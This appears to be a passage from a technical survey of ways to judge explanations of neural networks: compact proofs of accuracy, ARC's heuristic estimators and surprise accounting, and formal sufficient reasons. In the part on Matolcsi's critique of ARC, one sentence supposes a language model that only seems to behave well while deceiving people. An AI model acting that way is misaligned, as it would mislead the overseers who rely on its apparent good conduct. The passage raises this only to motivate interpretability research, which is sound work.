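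Two more facts let the verifier remove another factor of $v$. Numbers well below the largest get very little weight, so the verifier can treat them as a group and assume that each does as much harm as the worst of them. The direct path also contributes little, so the verifier can work out its worst effect once instead of separately for each possible largest number.

Taking the worst case of each part separately can make a bound much looser than necessary. Suppose an output is the sum of two parts that depend on the same value $y$. When $y$ is 1, the first part is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. When $y$ is 2, the first part is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. The sum is never below 9, but adding the separate minimums gives −1, because the two minimums occur at different values of $y$. Moving the second part's average for each $y$ into the first part fixes this. The first part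 is then always 10, the remainder is at least −1, and the bound is 9. Gross and colleagues call this the mean+diff trick.

The last kind of saving is possible because attention depends only on size. The table of attention scores has one main component, about 620 times as large as the next. The verifier can compute that component and bound the rest without multiplying out the whole table.

The 102 proof strategies are brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

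| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic: combinations of three values | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic: combinations of two values | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same without the mean+diff trick | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, with the main component of attention | 67.5% | 4 million |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest limits on attention and the direct path | 28.3% | 2 million |

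The cubic proof offers by far the best tradeoff, since it gives up less than five percentage points and takes about four million times less computation to check. The last two strategies reduce the computation needed to check the attention part as networks grow, but the total barely changes because the output part still needs a full multiplication. Gross and colleagues suspect that they could not shorten that step because they do not understand how the network does its copying.

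The savings are larger for longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy.

Gross and colleagues measure understanding separately by counting the free numbers that an explanation leaves for the verifier to fill in. Brute force leaves about a billion (64 outputs for each of the 16.8 million lists), the cubic proof about 16,000, and most sub-cubic proofs about 8,000. Shorter proofs leave fewer free numbers, partly because proof length and the count of free numbers both reflect how much the verifier has to check case by case.

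### Faithfulness and tightness

If the proof view is right, an explanation that fits a network more closely should give a tighter bound from a proof of the same length. We can test this on the 151 networks because the claim that attention depends on size alone is closer to the truth for some than for others. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, expected tightness rises from 54% for a network whose main component is 500 times the next to 58% for one whose ratio is 700. The relationship is loose, with the ratio accounting for about 41% of the variation between networks.

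Across all the strategies, however, proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. More understanding allows more compression, which nearly always loses some information. A fair comparison therefore has to hold either the proof length or the tightness of the bound fixed.

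### Structureless error

The shortest proofs have weak guarantees mainly because of the numbers left over after the verifier has taken out the parts it can describe. These numbers are small and look random. They have little effect on the network's answers, but a proof has to show this, and they have no pattern it can use. Gross and colleagues call this structureless error.

Worst cases add up much faster than random errors. Suppose we multiply two matrices of width 32 whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. Each entry of the product is a sum of 32 terms. A typical sum is about 6 from zero, but a proof that ignores the signs has to allow for 32. With four matrices, each entry is a sum of 32,768 terms, so the worst case is 32,768, while a typical sum is about 181 from zero.

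The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. The conference slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) report how much the error can vary within a row of such a product. The exact value is about 1.8. Multiplying some of the matrices and bounding the rest gives 5.7, while bounding at every step gives 97, which is large enough to make the guarantee worthless.

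In a network this small, the verifier can multiply the matrices out. Larger networks have non-linear steps such as ReLU between the matrices, and the verifier would have to consider every way those steps could interact. Gross told Filan that this amounts to running the network on all the inputs again.

### Choosing between rival explanations

Wu and colleagues used proofs to settle a disagreement about how networks combine two reorderings of five items into one. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. One team had concluded that the networks represent reorderings as matrices and multiply them, and another that each neuron sorts reorderings into families, such as all those that move item 2 to place 4.

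Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation, which accounts for the observations behind both. In the simplest case, the network stores five evenly spaced vectors, which the reorderings shuffle among themselves, and has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors. Their verifier works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which its correct answer beats the best wrong one. The explanation implies that this margin is the same for every input, so a single run is enough.
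3. Put an upper limit on how far the real network's outputs can be from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than that limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

The experiment covered 100 networks. Brute force took 2.20 seconds per network, and the new verifier took 0.75 seconds. The new verifier guaranteed close to 100% accuracy for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. A verifier based on the families explanation guaranteed 0% for all 100.

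Many of the failures had an identifiable cause. For instance, some networks lacked neurons for some of the pairs. The average guarantee was 91.7% among the 55 networks with no known departure from the explanation.

Interventions had been less informative. Wu and colleagues repeated the second team's interventions on a network that the families explanation could not fit and got results in the same direction as before, so the second team's results were only weak evidence for that team's explanation.

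### Towards larger networks

In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi described getting useful guarantees for much larger networks as an open problem. One idea is to change the network through training. Gross has advised projects that train a network further to suppress its structureless error, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi list as forthcoming a paper by Jaburi, Mehta and colleagues on training networks to match their explanations. However, a proof about the retrained network doesn't guarantee anything about the original. Training also can't remove everything that looks like noise, because some of it comes from circuits that are useful for other tasks.

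Another obstacle is that people have to write a new proof for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with a single set of features. The verifier assumes that the crosscoder is right and then bounds its error layer by layer:

$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+t_l$$

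Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error at layer $l$, $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an error, and $t_l$ is the new error at that layer. If every layer could triple an error, an initial error of 0.001 could grow to about 59 after ten layers.

To save work, the verifier has to calculate the effect of each feature separately instead of running every input. This is accurate only if features do not interact, and part of $t_l$ measures how much they interact. In ordinary crosscoders for a 33-million-parameter language model, the strongest feature at a neuron supplies only about 30% of the total feature contribution there. Penalising interactions during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations. The guarantee for the whole model is still too weak to be useful, but the guarantees for single layers are meaningful.

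*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) gets complete proofs at the scale of GPT-2 by claiming much less. It uses a solver, a program that checks logical and arithmetical statements, to verify a circuit that closes quotation marks. On a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, the circuit always matched its specification, and its answers stayed the same under any sufficiently small change to the final activations. Running the prompts would have shown the match, but the second result needs a proof because it covers infinitely many changes. To make the solver's task manageable, Somani removed one type of component from the network and replaced the circuit's attention heads with short programs, so the proof applies to the altered network.

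### A loose guarantee for a correct explanation

The main objection to the proof view is that an explanation can be right and still give a poor guarantee. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, provide a clear case. They studied the modular addition task from the earlier sections, with 59 in place of 113. Earlier work had described what goes into the network's middle layer and what comes out, but not how the layer does it. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral:

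$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

Here $k$ is one of the network's frequencies, and the cosine on the right is largest when $c$ is the correct answer to $a+b$. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, and the layer sums them.

When Yip and colleagues ran all the inputs, this account was off by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Their fast verifier could only guarantee an error of at most 48% to 70%, because it assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and that the rectangles' errors all point the same way, when they partly cancel.

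The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, thinks this problem rules out proofs for large networks. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a proof has to account for every interaction between parts of a network, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. Proving that something lacks structure is hard in general, so ARC uses estimates instead.

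Gross and colleagues reply that a loose bound reveals a gap in understanding. Gross separates the question of how an idealised network computes the answer from the question of why the real network stays close to the ideal. Yip and colleagues answer the first very well but have no short argument for why the errors cancel.

I would accept this reply only in part.

Both things to explain matter, but a single grade mixes them together. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why random errors don't build up, in which case no better explanation would tighten the bound. The grade also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. For example, the mean+diff trick raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same compute.

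Wu and colleagues draw the more modest conclusion that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a loose one is only weak evidence against it. In causal scrubbing, by contrast, a failure is stronger evidence against an explanation than a success is for it. On a small network, researchers can tell whether a loose bound comes from the explanation or the proof by measuring the true error, as Yip and colleagues did. On a network too large for brute force, they can only estimate that error from a sample of inputs.

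## The estimation view: an explanation should predict behaviour without running the network

On the estimation view, an explanation of a network is good if it lets someone estimate the network's behaviour without running the network on sample inputs. ARC prefers estimates to proofs because an estimate can treat structureless error as random instead of allowing for the worst case, though an estimate comes with no guarantee. For the transformers that find the largest of four numbers, ARC produced an estimate that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. This estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the lower bounds from the shortened proofs.

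### The presumption of independence

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the basic rule that we should treat two quantities as unrelated until an argument shows a relation between them. Mathematicians often reason this way informally. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are 0s, but if we treat the digits as random, 1/10 is the natural estimate.

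Suppose two hidden values in a network, $X$ and $Y$, are each either 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.5. We want the average of their product, which is the share of inputs on which both are 1. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[XY]=\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]+\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$, measures how much the two values rise and fall together. If nobody has given a reason to think they are related, we set it to 0 and estimate 0.25. If someone then argues that the two values share an input and that their covariance is 0.2, the estimate rises to 0.45. From the two means alone, we could prove only that the answer is between 0 and 0.5.

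New arguments can also lower an estimate. In the four-input network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are each 1 on a quarter of the binary inputs, so by default we estimate that both are 1 on a sixteenth of them. But $x_1$ can't be both larger and smaller than $x_2$, so the two neurons are never active together. Their covariance is therefore −1/16, which lowers the estimate to 0.

### Heuristic estimators

A heuristic estimator is an algorithm $\mathbb{G}$ that takes a precisely defined quantity $Y$ and an argument $\pi$, and returns a best guess of $Y$, written $\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\pi)$. In the first example, $\mathbb{G}$ returns 0.25 when $\pi$ is empty and 0.45 when $\pi$ contains the argument about covariance. ARC calls $\pi$ a heuristic explanation when it accounts for something a network does.

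Nobody has built a heuristic estimator that works for every kind of quantity and argument. ARC first tried to narrow down what one would be like by listing coherence properties that it should have:

1. Linearity. The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, so $\mathbb{G}(aX+bY\mid\pi)=a\,\mathbb{G}(X\mid\pi)+b\,\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\pi)$.
2. Respect for proofs. If someone supplies a proof that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate can't be negative.
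3. Unpredictable errors. The estimator should not be able to foresee its own mistakes, so $\mathbb{G}(Y-\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\pi)\mid\pi)=0$. An estimator that returned 0.25 while expecting the true value to be 0.1 higher should have returned 0.35.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, an ARC paper from 2024, strengthens the third property. If $\pi'$ is part of a longer argument $\pi$, then

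$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\pi)\mid\pi'\big)=\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\pi')$$

New arguments may change an estimate, but the estimator should not be able to predict the direction of the change. In the first example, before anyone mentions covariance, the best guess for the revised estimate is still 0.25.

It is often hard to check whether a particular estimator has this property. The properties also don't determine which of two arguments explains a network better, so ARC needed a separate way to grade explanations.

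### Surprise accounting

ARC grades a heuristic explanation by asking how surprising the behaviour still is once someone has the explanation. It measures surprise in bits. An outcome with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin that lands heads gives one bit and ten heads in a row give ten. The grade is a sum of two parts, and lower is better:

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

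The first part counts how many times something in the explanation happened to work out for no stated reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would be if the explanation were all we knew.

ARC illustrates the sum with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its eight true-or-false inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

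Without an explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the behaviour has a surprise of 256 bits. We can reduce this in three steps.

1. The final gate is an OR gate. It could have been an AND gate, so noticing this costs one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE is now less surprising.
2. The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern. In the first layer, an input has a NOT gate in one half exactly when its counterpart in the other half does not. In later layers, the counterparts always match. Noticing this for 15 pairs costs 15 bits. It implies that the two halves tend to disagree slightly, which raises the probability of TRUE from 75% to about 78%.
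3. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and the reverse. There are seven such pairs, so this costs seven bits. Together with the second step, it means that the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

| Explanation so far | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
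|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| And the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| And the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The second step uses 15 bits and saves only slightly more, but the third step wouldn't work without it. An automatic search that kept only steps with a large immediate net saving would miss the complete explanation.

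This way of counting penalises an explanation that merely restates the behaviour. Suppose someone explains the circuit with a table that lists TRUE for each of the 256 inputs. The table leaves no surprise about the outputs, but its 256 entries all turned out to be TRUE for no stated reason. The explanation therefore counts as 256 bits, and the total is the same as with no explanation. ARC accepts a lookup table when no explanation has a lower total, which may be the case for a network that has memorised unrelated facts.

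The two parts of the sum correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. Both parts are measured in bits, so they can be added, whereas the proof view has no fixed way to weigh a shorter proof against a tighter bound. The best explanation of the circuit is also a proof, but a best explanation doesn't have to be one. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, whose outputs are designed to look random, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the outputs as random.

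ARC also uses the total to judge when to stop looking for patterns, by comparing it with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. In the example, someone generated the top half at random and built the bottom half to be its opposite, so there is no further pattern to find. Both numbers are much harder to determine for a real network. Noticing an OR gate counts as one bit because the gate could only have been one of two kinds, but there is no equally obvious way to count the bits for noticing a pattern among a billion weights.

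### The matching sampling principle

ARC says it had no benchmark for judging whether an estimate was good enough until 2025, when it chose random sampling. Sampling estimates a network's average output by running the network on $N$ random inputs and averaging the results. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by $N$.

In the four-input network, an estimate based on structure does better than sampling. On random binary inputs, the two inputs in each pair differ half the time. The pairs share no inputs, so exactly one pair differs half the time. The output is 0.01 in those cases, which makes the average output exactly 0.005. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.0005, a tenth of the answer.

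ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that structure can always do at least as well as sampling. This conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on a random input $x$, where $c$ is a second input, the context, that determines which question we are asking about the network. The principle holds that every network architecture has an estimator $\mathbb{G}$, and every setting of the weights has an explanation $\pi$ that is at most about as long as the weights, such that

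$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

The right-hand side is the error of sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and $\mathbb{G}$ is allowed about as much time as those runs take. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the estimator must be at least as accurate as 100 samples, using no more than about the time of 100 runs.

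The context prevents cheating. In an earlier version of the principle without it, $\pi$ could contain the network's average output, and $\mathbb{G}$ could return that number. With the context, $\mathbb{G}$ has to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, and an explanation of limited length can't contain all the answers. Unlike the verifier in a compact proof, $\mathbb{G}$ can rely on $\pi$ without checking that it is true.

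The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning that it works out the answer from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of this, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives a working rule that the estimator must never assume unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. We run it on 100 of the inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the overall average. A mechanistic estimator uses the 100 observed results but keeps the estimate of 0 for the other inputs, so it returns 100/1,024, or about 0.1. To return 1, it needs an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

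The rule also applies inside the network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sample inputs, a mechanistic estimator can't assume they are correlated in general. So an interchange intervention accuracy measured on a sample of inputs could not be part of a mechanistic estimate, however high it was.

ARC argues that an estimator under this restriction could still keep up with sampling, because any difference that sampling can detect must have a cause that an explanation could include. For example, a circuit with 100 binary inputs might output 1 on 49% of them when a simple argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal this difference. One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit share inputs, which $\pi$ can include. Another is that only the first ten inputs matter and that, by chance, the circuit outputs 1 on slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. Then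 $\pi$ only has to list the ten inputs, and $\mathbb{G}$ can check the combinations itself. When the answer depends on chance details like these and there is only time to check some of the combinations, ARC expects to do only slightly better than sampling.

ARC expects much larger gains when an estimator has structure to use, especially for rare events. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent things go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability from a few million samples and multiply them to get $10^{-18}$. Without this knowledge, they would need about $10^{18}$ samples to see the disaster once.

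According to a summary of an ARC talk, *Low probability estimation*, the principle could formally define mechanistic interpretability in a way that connects directly to practical value. Under this definition, we have explained a network when we can use its structure to answer typical questions about it at least as accurately as by running it for the same amount of time. Only the estimator has to use the explanation, so people don't have to understand it, and ARC expects that it may be as large as the network and just as hard to read. This is the biggest difference from the internal-mechanism view, which depends on the hope that people can follow what a network has learned. The definition is incomplete until someone says exactly what "mechanistic" means.

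### Random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested this approach on untrained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. Each layer of an MLP multiplies the previous layer's values by a table of weights and then applies a function such as ReLU. The estimator receives the weights of one particular network and has to estimate that network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

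For a single neuron, we can calculate the average output exactly without sampling. For example, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6x_1+0.8x_2)$ has two independent inputs, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum inside the brackets is also normal, with mean 0 and variance $0.36+0.64=1$. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so the average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.40.

Later layers are harder because their inputs have already passed through ReLU and are no longer normal. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues describe these distributions by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are means and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are 0 for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The method, cumulant propagation, has four steps:

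1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has variance 1, and every other cumulant is 0.
2. When the network multiplies by weights, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones with an exact formula.
3. When the network applies ReLU, replace ReLU with a polynomial that approximates it well over the neuron's likely values, and use the polynomial to estimate the new cumulants.
4. Continue to the last layer and return the estimated mean of the output.

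The method tracks cumulants up to order $K$. With $K=2$ it tracks relations between pairs of neurons, and with $K=3$ it also tracks relations among triples. It mostly treats higher-order relations as absent, which is a form of the presumption of independence.

Two different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly related, and the relation weakens as the network gets wider. But a neuron is perfectly related to itself, so terms in which the same neuron appears more than once stay large. The method therefore handles these terms separately, and for odd $K$ it also tracks one summary number of the next order. With these two adjustments, the squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the network's width. For $K=3$, doubling the width makes the squared error about eight times smaller. Without the adjustments, the error does not fall as the network gets wider.

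For a network of width $n$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, which is faster by a factor of $n$. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activations instead of ReLU, and a small error, with $\varepsilon^2$ no larger than about $1/n^2$.

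For ReLU, they tested networks of width 256 and took the average of about 17 billion samples as the correct answer. With two hidden layers, their best methods did about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, these methods did 10 to 100 times better. With eight, they fell behind sampling once $K$ reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

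These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the new methods often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has yet made a serious effort to optimise them for real hardware.

The results for rare events matter more for ARC's purposes. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability of a large value. They gave their method about as much computation as it takes to run 5,695 samples. With that many samples, guessing 0 is more accurate than sampling for any event rarer than one in 5,695. Their method's error was below 30% of the true probability even for events 100 times rarer than that, or about two in a million.

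### From random to trained networks

A random network has no learned structure to explain. ARC's method for these networks works without any explanation $\pi$, so the results support the default assumptions but don't yet test whether explanations can improve on them. ARC compares its programme to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case. The inductive step would be a procedure for updating the explanation each time training changes the weights.

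Training can break the assumptions that make cumulant propagation work. The low-order cumulants contain most of the information in a random network, but in a trained network a particular relation among many neurons may matter, and a method that tracks only low orders would miss it. ARC suspects that $\pi$ could specify which of these relations the estimator should track. It has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer of weights, where $\pi$ lists facts about the trained weights. But *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem about learned structure, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

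ARC's best guess is that $\pi$ should be some kind of compressed description of how the network came about. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero learned without any examples from people, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers used in training are enough to reproduce its weights exactly. This description is very short, but reproducing the network from it takes as much computation as the original training. An explanation might therefore consist of several programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run.

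There is also a theoretical reason to follow a network through training instead of analysing it afterwards. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could efficiently learn anything from the code except which outputs it gives for which inputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, no practical analysis of the finished network could recover its structure. ARC plans to avoid the problem by recording structure as training adds it. The plan requires that finding the explanation take about as much computation as training, which would roughly double the total.

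In August 2026, Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director and described its plan in *Returning to ARC*. Researchers would find explanations of how a network behaves in training, use them to predict its behaviour in new situations, and then train against those predictions. The plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. It also assumes that explaining something is not much harder than finding it, so that a process similar to training could produce explanations. Christiano gives this second assumption less than even odds, and puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the plan fails, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

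### Criticism of the programme

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob criticised ARC's approach in a comment on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) by Jacob Hilton of ARC, who once called it probably the best criticism he had read. Vaintrob thinks that methods for deciding what to treat as independent are useful, but sees little evidence that they are the right foundation for explaining networks. For example, surprise accounting can measure how good an explanation is once someone has interpreted the system, but a better theory of independence would not necessarily help anyone interpret it in the first place. Vaintrob compares ARC's confidence to Stephen Wolfram's confidence that a theory based on simple grid-like programs will describe all of physics. He would also like the research to engage more with real networks, and asks what the right independence assumption would be for the random-looking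 texture of a cat's fur in an image model.

Hilton's reply separates several claims that ARC might be making. He is comfortable defending the broadest one, that researchers should look for a mathematical notion of explanation and not rely on stories about what parts of a network do. He finds it promising to require that explanations fit ideas from information theory, such as surprise accounting, but he considers basing them on independence only a reasonable best guess. He thinks the specific coherence properties are probably too narrow and says that ARC had focused on them too much. His main argument for the mathematical approach is that existing interpretability work has rarely beaten simpler methods at practical tasks. Vaintrob answers that most science would fail this test, since Darwin would have earned no credit until someone used his ideas to breed better crops.

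The 2026 results count as some progress by Hilton's standard, because they beat a simple method at a well-defined task. They do not address Vaintrob's doubts, which are about networks that have learned something about the world.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (David Matolcsi, 2025) raises a more specific problem. If a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama", the reason lies in world history, and nothing inside the model explains it. An explanation of the model therefore has to accept some facts like this as given. But then someone could also accept as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, which needs explaining if the model might be deceiving them. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts an explanation may accept. He had worked at ARC for over a year and left because he had come to doubt its plans, and he gave the full programme about a 0% chance of success.

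In 2025, an ARC researcher accepted that no realistic application could avoid this problem. By 2026, ARC had taken the bolder position that an explanation may take as given only facts about data from the outside world, and that these should be as simple as possible. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" is simple, but the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts would not choose it. Everything that results from computation alone needs an explanation. For example, an estimator should be able to work out how much losing a queen reduces a chess-playing network's chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than by having the two play a number of games. ARC has not done this for any chess network, but the new position is easier to refute than the old one, because ARC can no longer excuse such a failure by calling the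 value of a queen a brute fact.

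## The logical view: an explanation is a set of input features that guarantees a decision

On the logical view, an explanation of a network's decision on an input is a set of features of that input that guarantees the decision. For example, an applicant's income and debts might guarantee that a network rejects a loan application, whatever else the form contains. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, whereas an estimate can be slightly off and still be useful. The claim also concerns one decision, while compact proofs concern average accuracy.

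### Sufficient reasons

Let $f$ be the function from inputs to decisions, $x$ the input in question and $S$ a set of features. The set $S$ guarantees the decision if

$$f(x_S;z_{\bar S})=f(x)\quad\text{for every input } z$$

The left side is the decision on a mixed input, which takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and all the others from $z$. $S$ is a sufficient reason if it guarantees the decision and no smaller subset of $S$ does. The term comes from *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), and many researchers say "abductive explanation" instead.

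Consider a rule with three binary features:

$$f(x)=(x_1\text{ and }x_2)\text{ or }x_3$$

On the input (1, 1, 0), the only sufficient reason is $\{x_1,x_2\}$. While both features stay at 1, the output is 1 whatever $x_3$ is, but if either can vary, the output can become 0. On the input (1, 1, 1), the two sufficient reasons are $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$.

*Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives the example of a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s in images of 256 pixels. For one image of a 0, three white pixels are a sufficient reason, so the network will answer 0 for any image with those three white pixels, even if the other 253 are random noise. This is a serious weakness, and a reader can understand it without looking at the network's weights.

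A sufficient reason also depends on which inputs are possible. Suppose that in the rule above, $x_1$ means "has a driving licence" and $x_2$ means "is an adult", so $x_2$ is 1 whenever $x_1$ is. Then $x_1$ alone guarantees the decision on (1, 1, 0). *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) shows that ignoring such constraints can make reasons longer than necessary.

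When features have more than two values, a sufficient reason can be too specific. In another of Darwiche's examples, a decision tree diagnoses a patient who has diabetes, is overweight and has type A blood. Diabetes and type A blood together are a sufficient reason, but diabetes and type B blood would guarantee the same diagnosis. Darwiche therefore also defines general sufficient reasons, which can include conditions such as "type A or B".

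### Contrastive explanations

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the decision while all other features stay the same. For the rule above, changing either $x_1$ or $x_2$ changes the decision on the input (1, 1, 0). On (1, 1, 1), $x_3$ must change together with $x_1$ or $x_2$.

Any change that alters the decision must affect every sufficient reason, because any reason left intact would still guarantee the old decision. The contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal sets of features that overlap with every sufficient reason. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a university applicant whose rejection has two sufficient reasons. One is a low SAT score, a medium grade average and a failed interview, and the other is a failed essay and a failed interview. The failed interview is in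 both, so the interview alone is a contrastive explanation.

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where only one alternative decision matters. The paper's example is a stop sign, which is much more dangerous to mistake for a 60 km/h sign than for a no-passing sign. The method ranks pixels by how strongly they could push the network towards the dangerous answer. It then finds how many of the top-ranked pixels can all change by a small amount without the dangerous answer overtaking the correct one. This guarantee has the opposite form to a sufficient reason, because the listed pixels vary and the others stay fixed.

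### Why these explanations are hard to compute

One counterexample is enough to show that a set of features does not guarantee a decision, but proving that it does requires ruling out every counterexample, and 100 free binary features have about $10^{30}$ combinations. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that this check is coNP-complete for networks with several layers, so no known method is fast on all of them. The check is easy for a perceptron, which only adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold.

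Even finding one sufficient reason is hard in general. If a function gives the same decision on every input, its only sufficient reason is the empty set. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) observes that a fast way to find sufficient reasons would therefore also be a fast way to check whether any given logical formula is always true, which is a well-known hard problem.

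The standard method starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one by one. A feature stays free if the remaining fixed features still guarantee the decision; otherwise the method fixes it again. This takes one check per feature, and the result depends on the order. On the input (1, 1, 1), freeing $x_1$ first leads to $\{x_3\}$, while freeing $x_3$ first leads to $\{x_1,x_2\}$. Both sets are minimal, but only $\{x_3\}$ is the smallest. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a network is even harder, because it requires searching through the possible sets as well as checking them.

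An absolute guarantee can also require so many features that it tells people little. Researchers therefore often ask only that the decision stay the same with probability at least $\delta$ when the other features vary at random:

$$\Pr_z\big[f(z)=f(x)\mid z_S=x_S\big]\ge\delta$$

On the input (1, 1, 0), if each free feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, fixing $x_1$ alone preserves the decision 75% of the time. Fixing $x_3$ as well lowers this to 50%, because $x_3$ can no longer be 1. Freeing features one by one can therefore leave us with features we don't need. Suppose the threshold is 60% and we try to free $x_1$, then $x_2$, then $x_3$. Freeing either $x_1$ or $x_2$ would lower the probability to 50%, so we keep both and free only $x_3$. But with no features fixed, the probability is 62.5%, so we didn't need either of them.

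Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove that this problem disappears for global explanations, which concern a model's decisions in general. A global sufficient reason has to meet the threshold on average over inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\Pr_z\big[f(z)=f(x)\mid z_S=x_S\big]\Big]\ge\delta$$

Fixing more features never lowers this average. In the example, adding $x_3$ to $x_1$ raises it from about 56% to about 88%. If no single feature can be freed, no group can be freed either, so a search that frees one feature at a time ends at a minimal set.

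From this, they derive a sharp difference between global and local explanations:

- For decision trees with independent features, there is a fast method for finding a minimal global sufficient reason. The local version is NP-hard, so it has no fast method unless P = NP.
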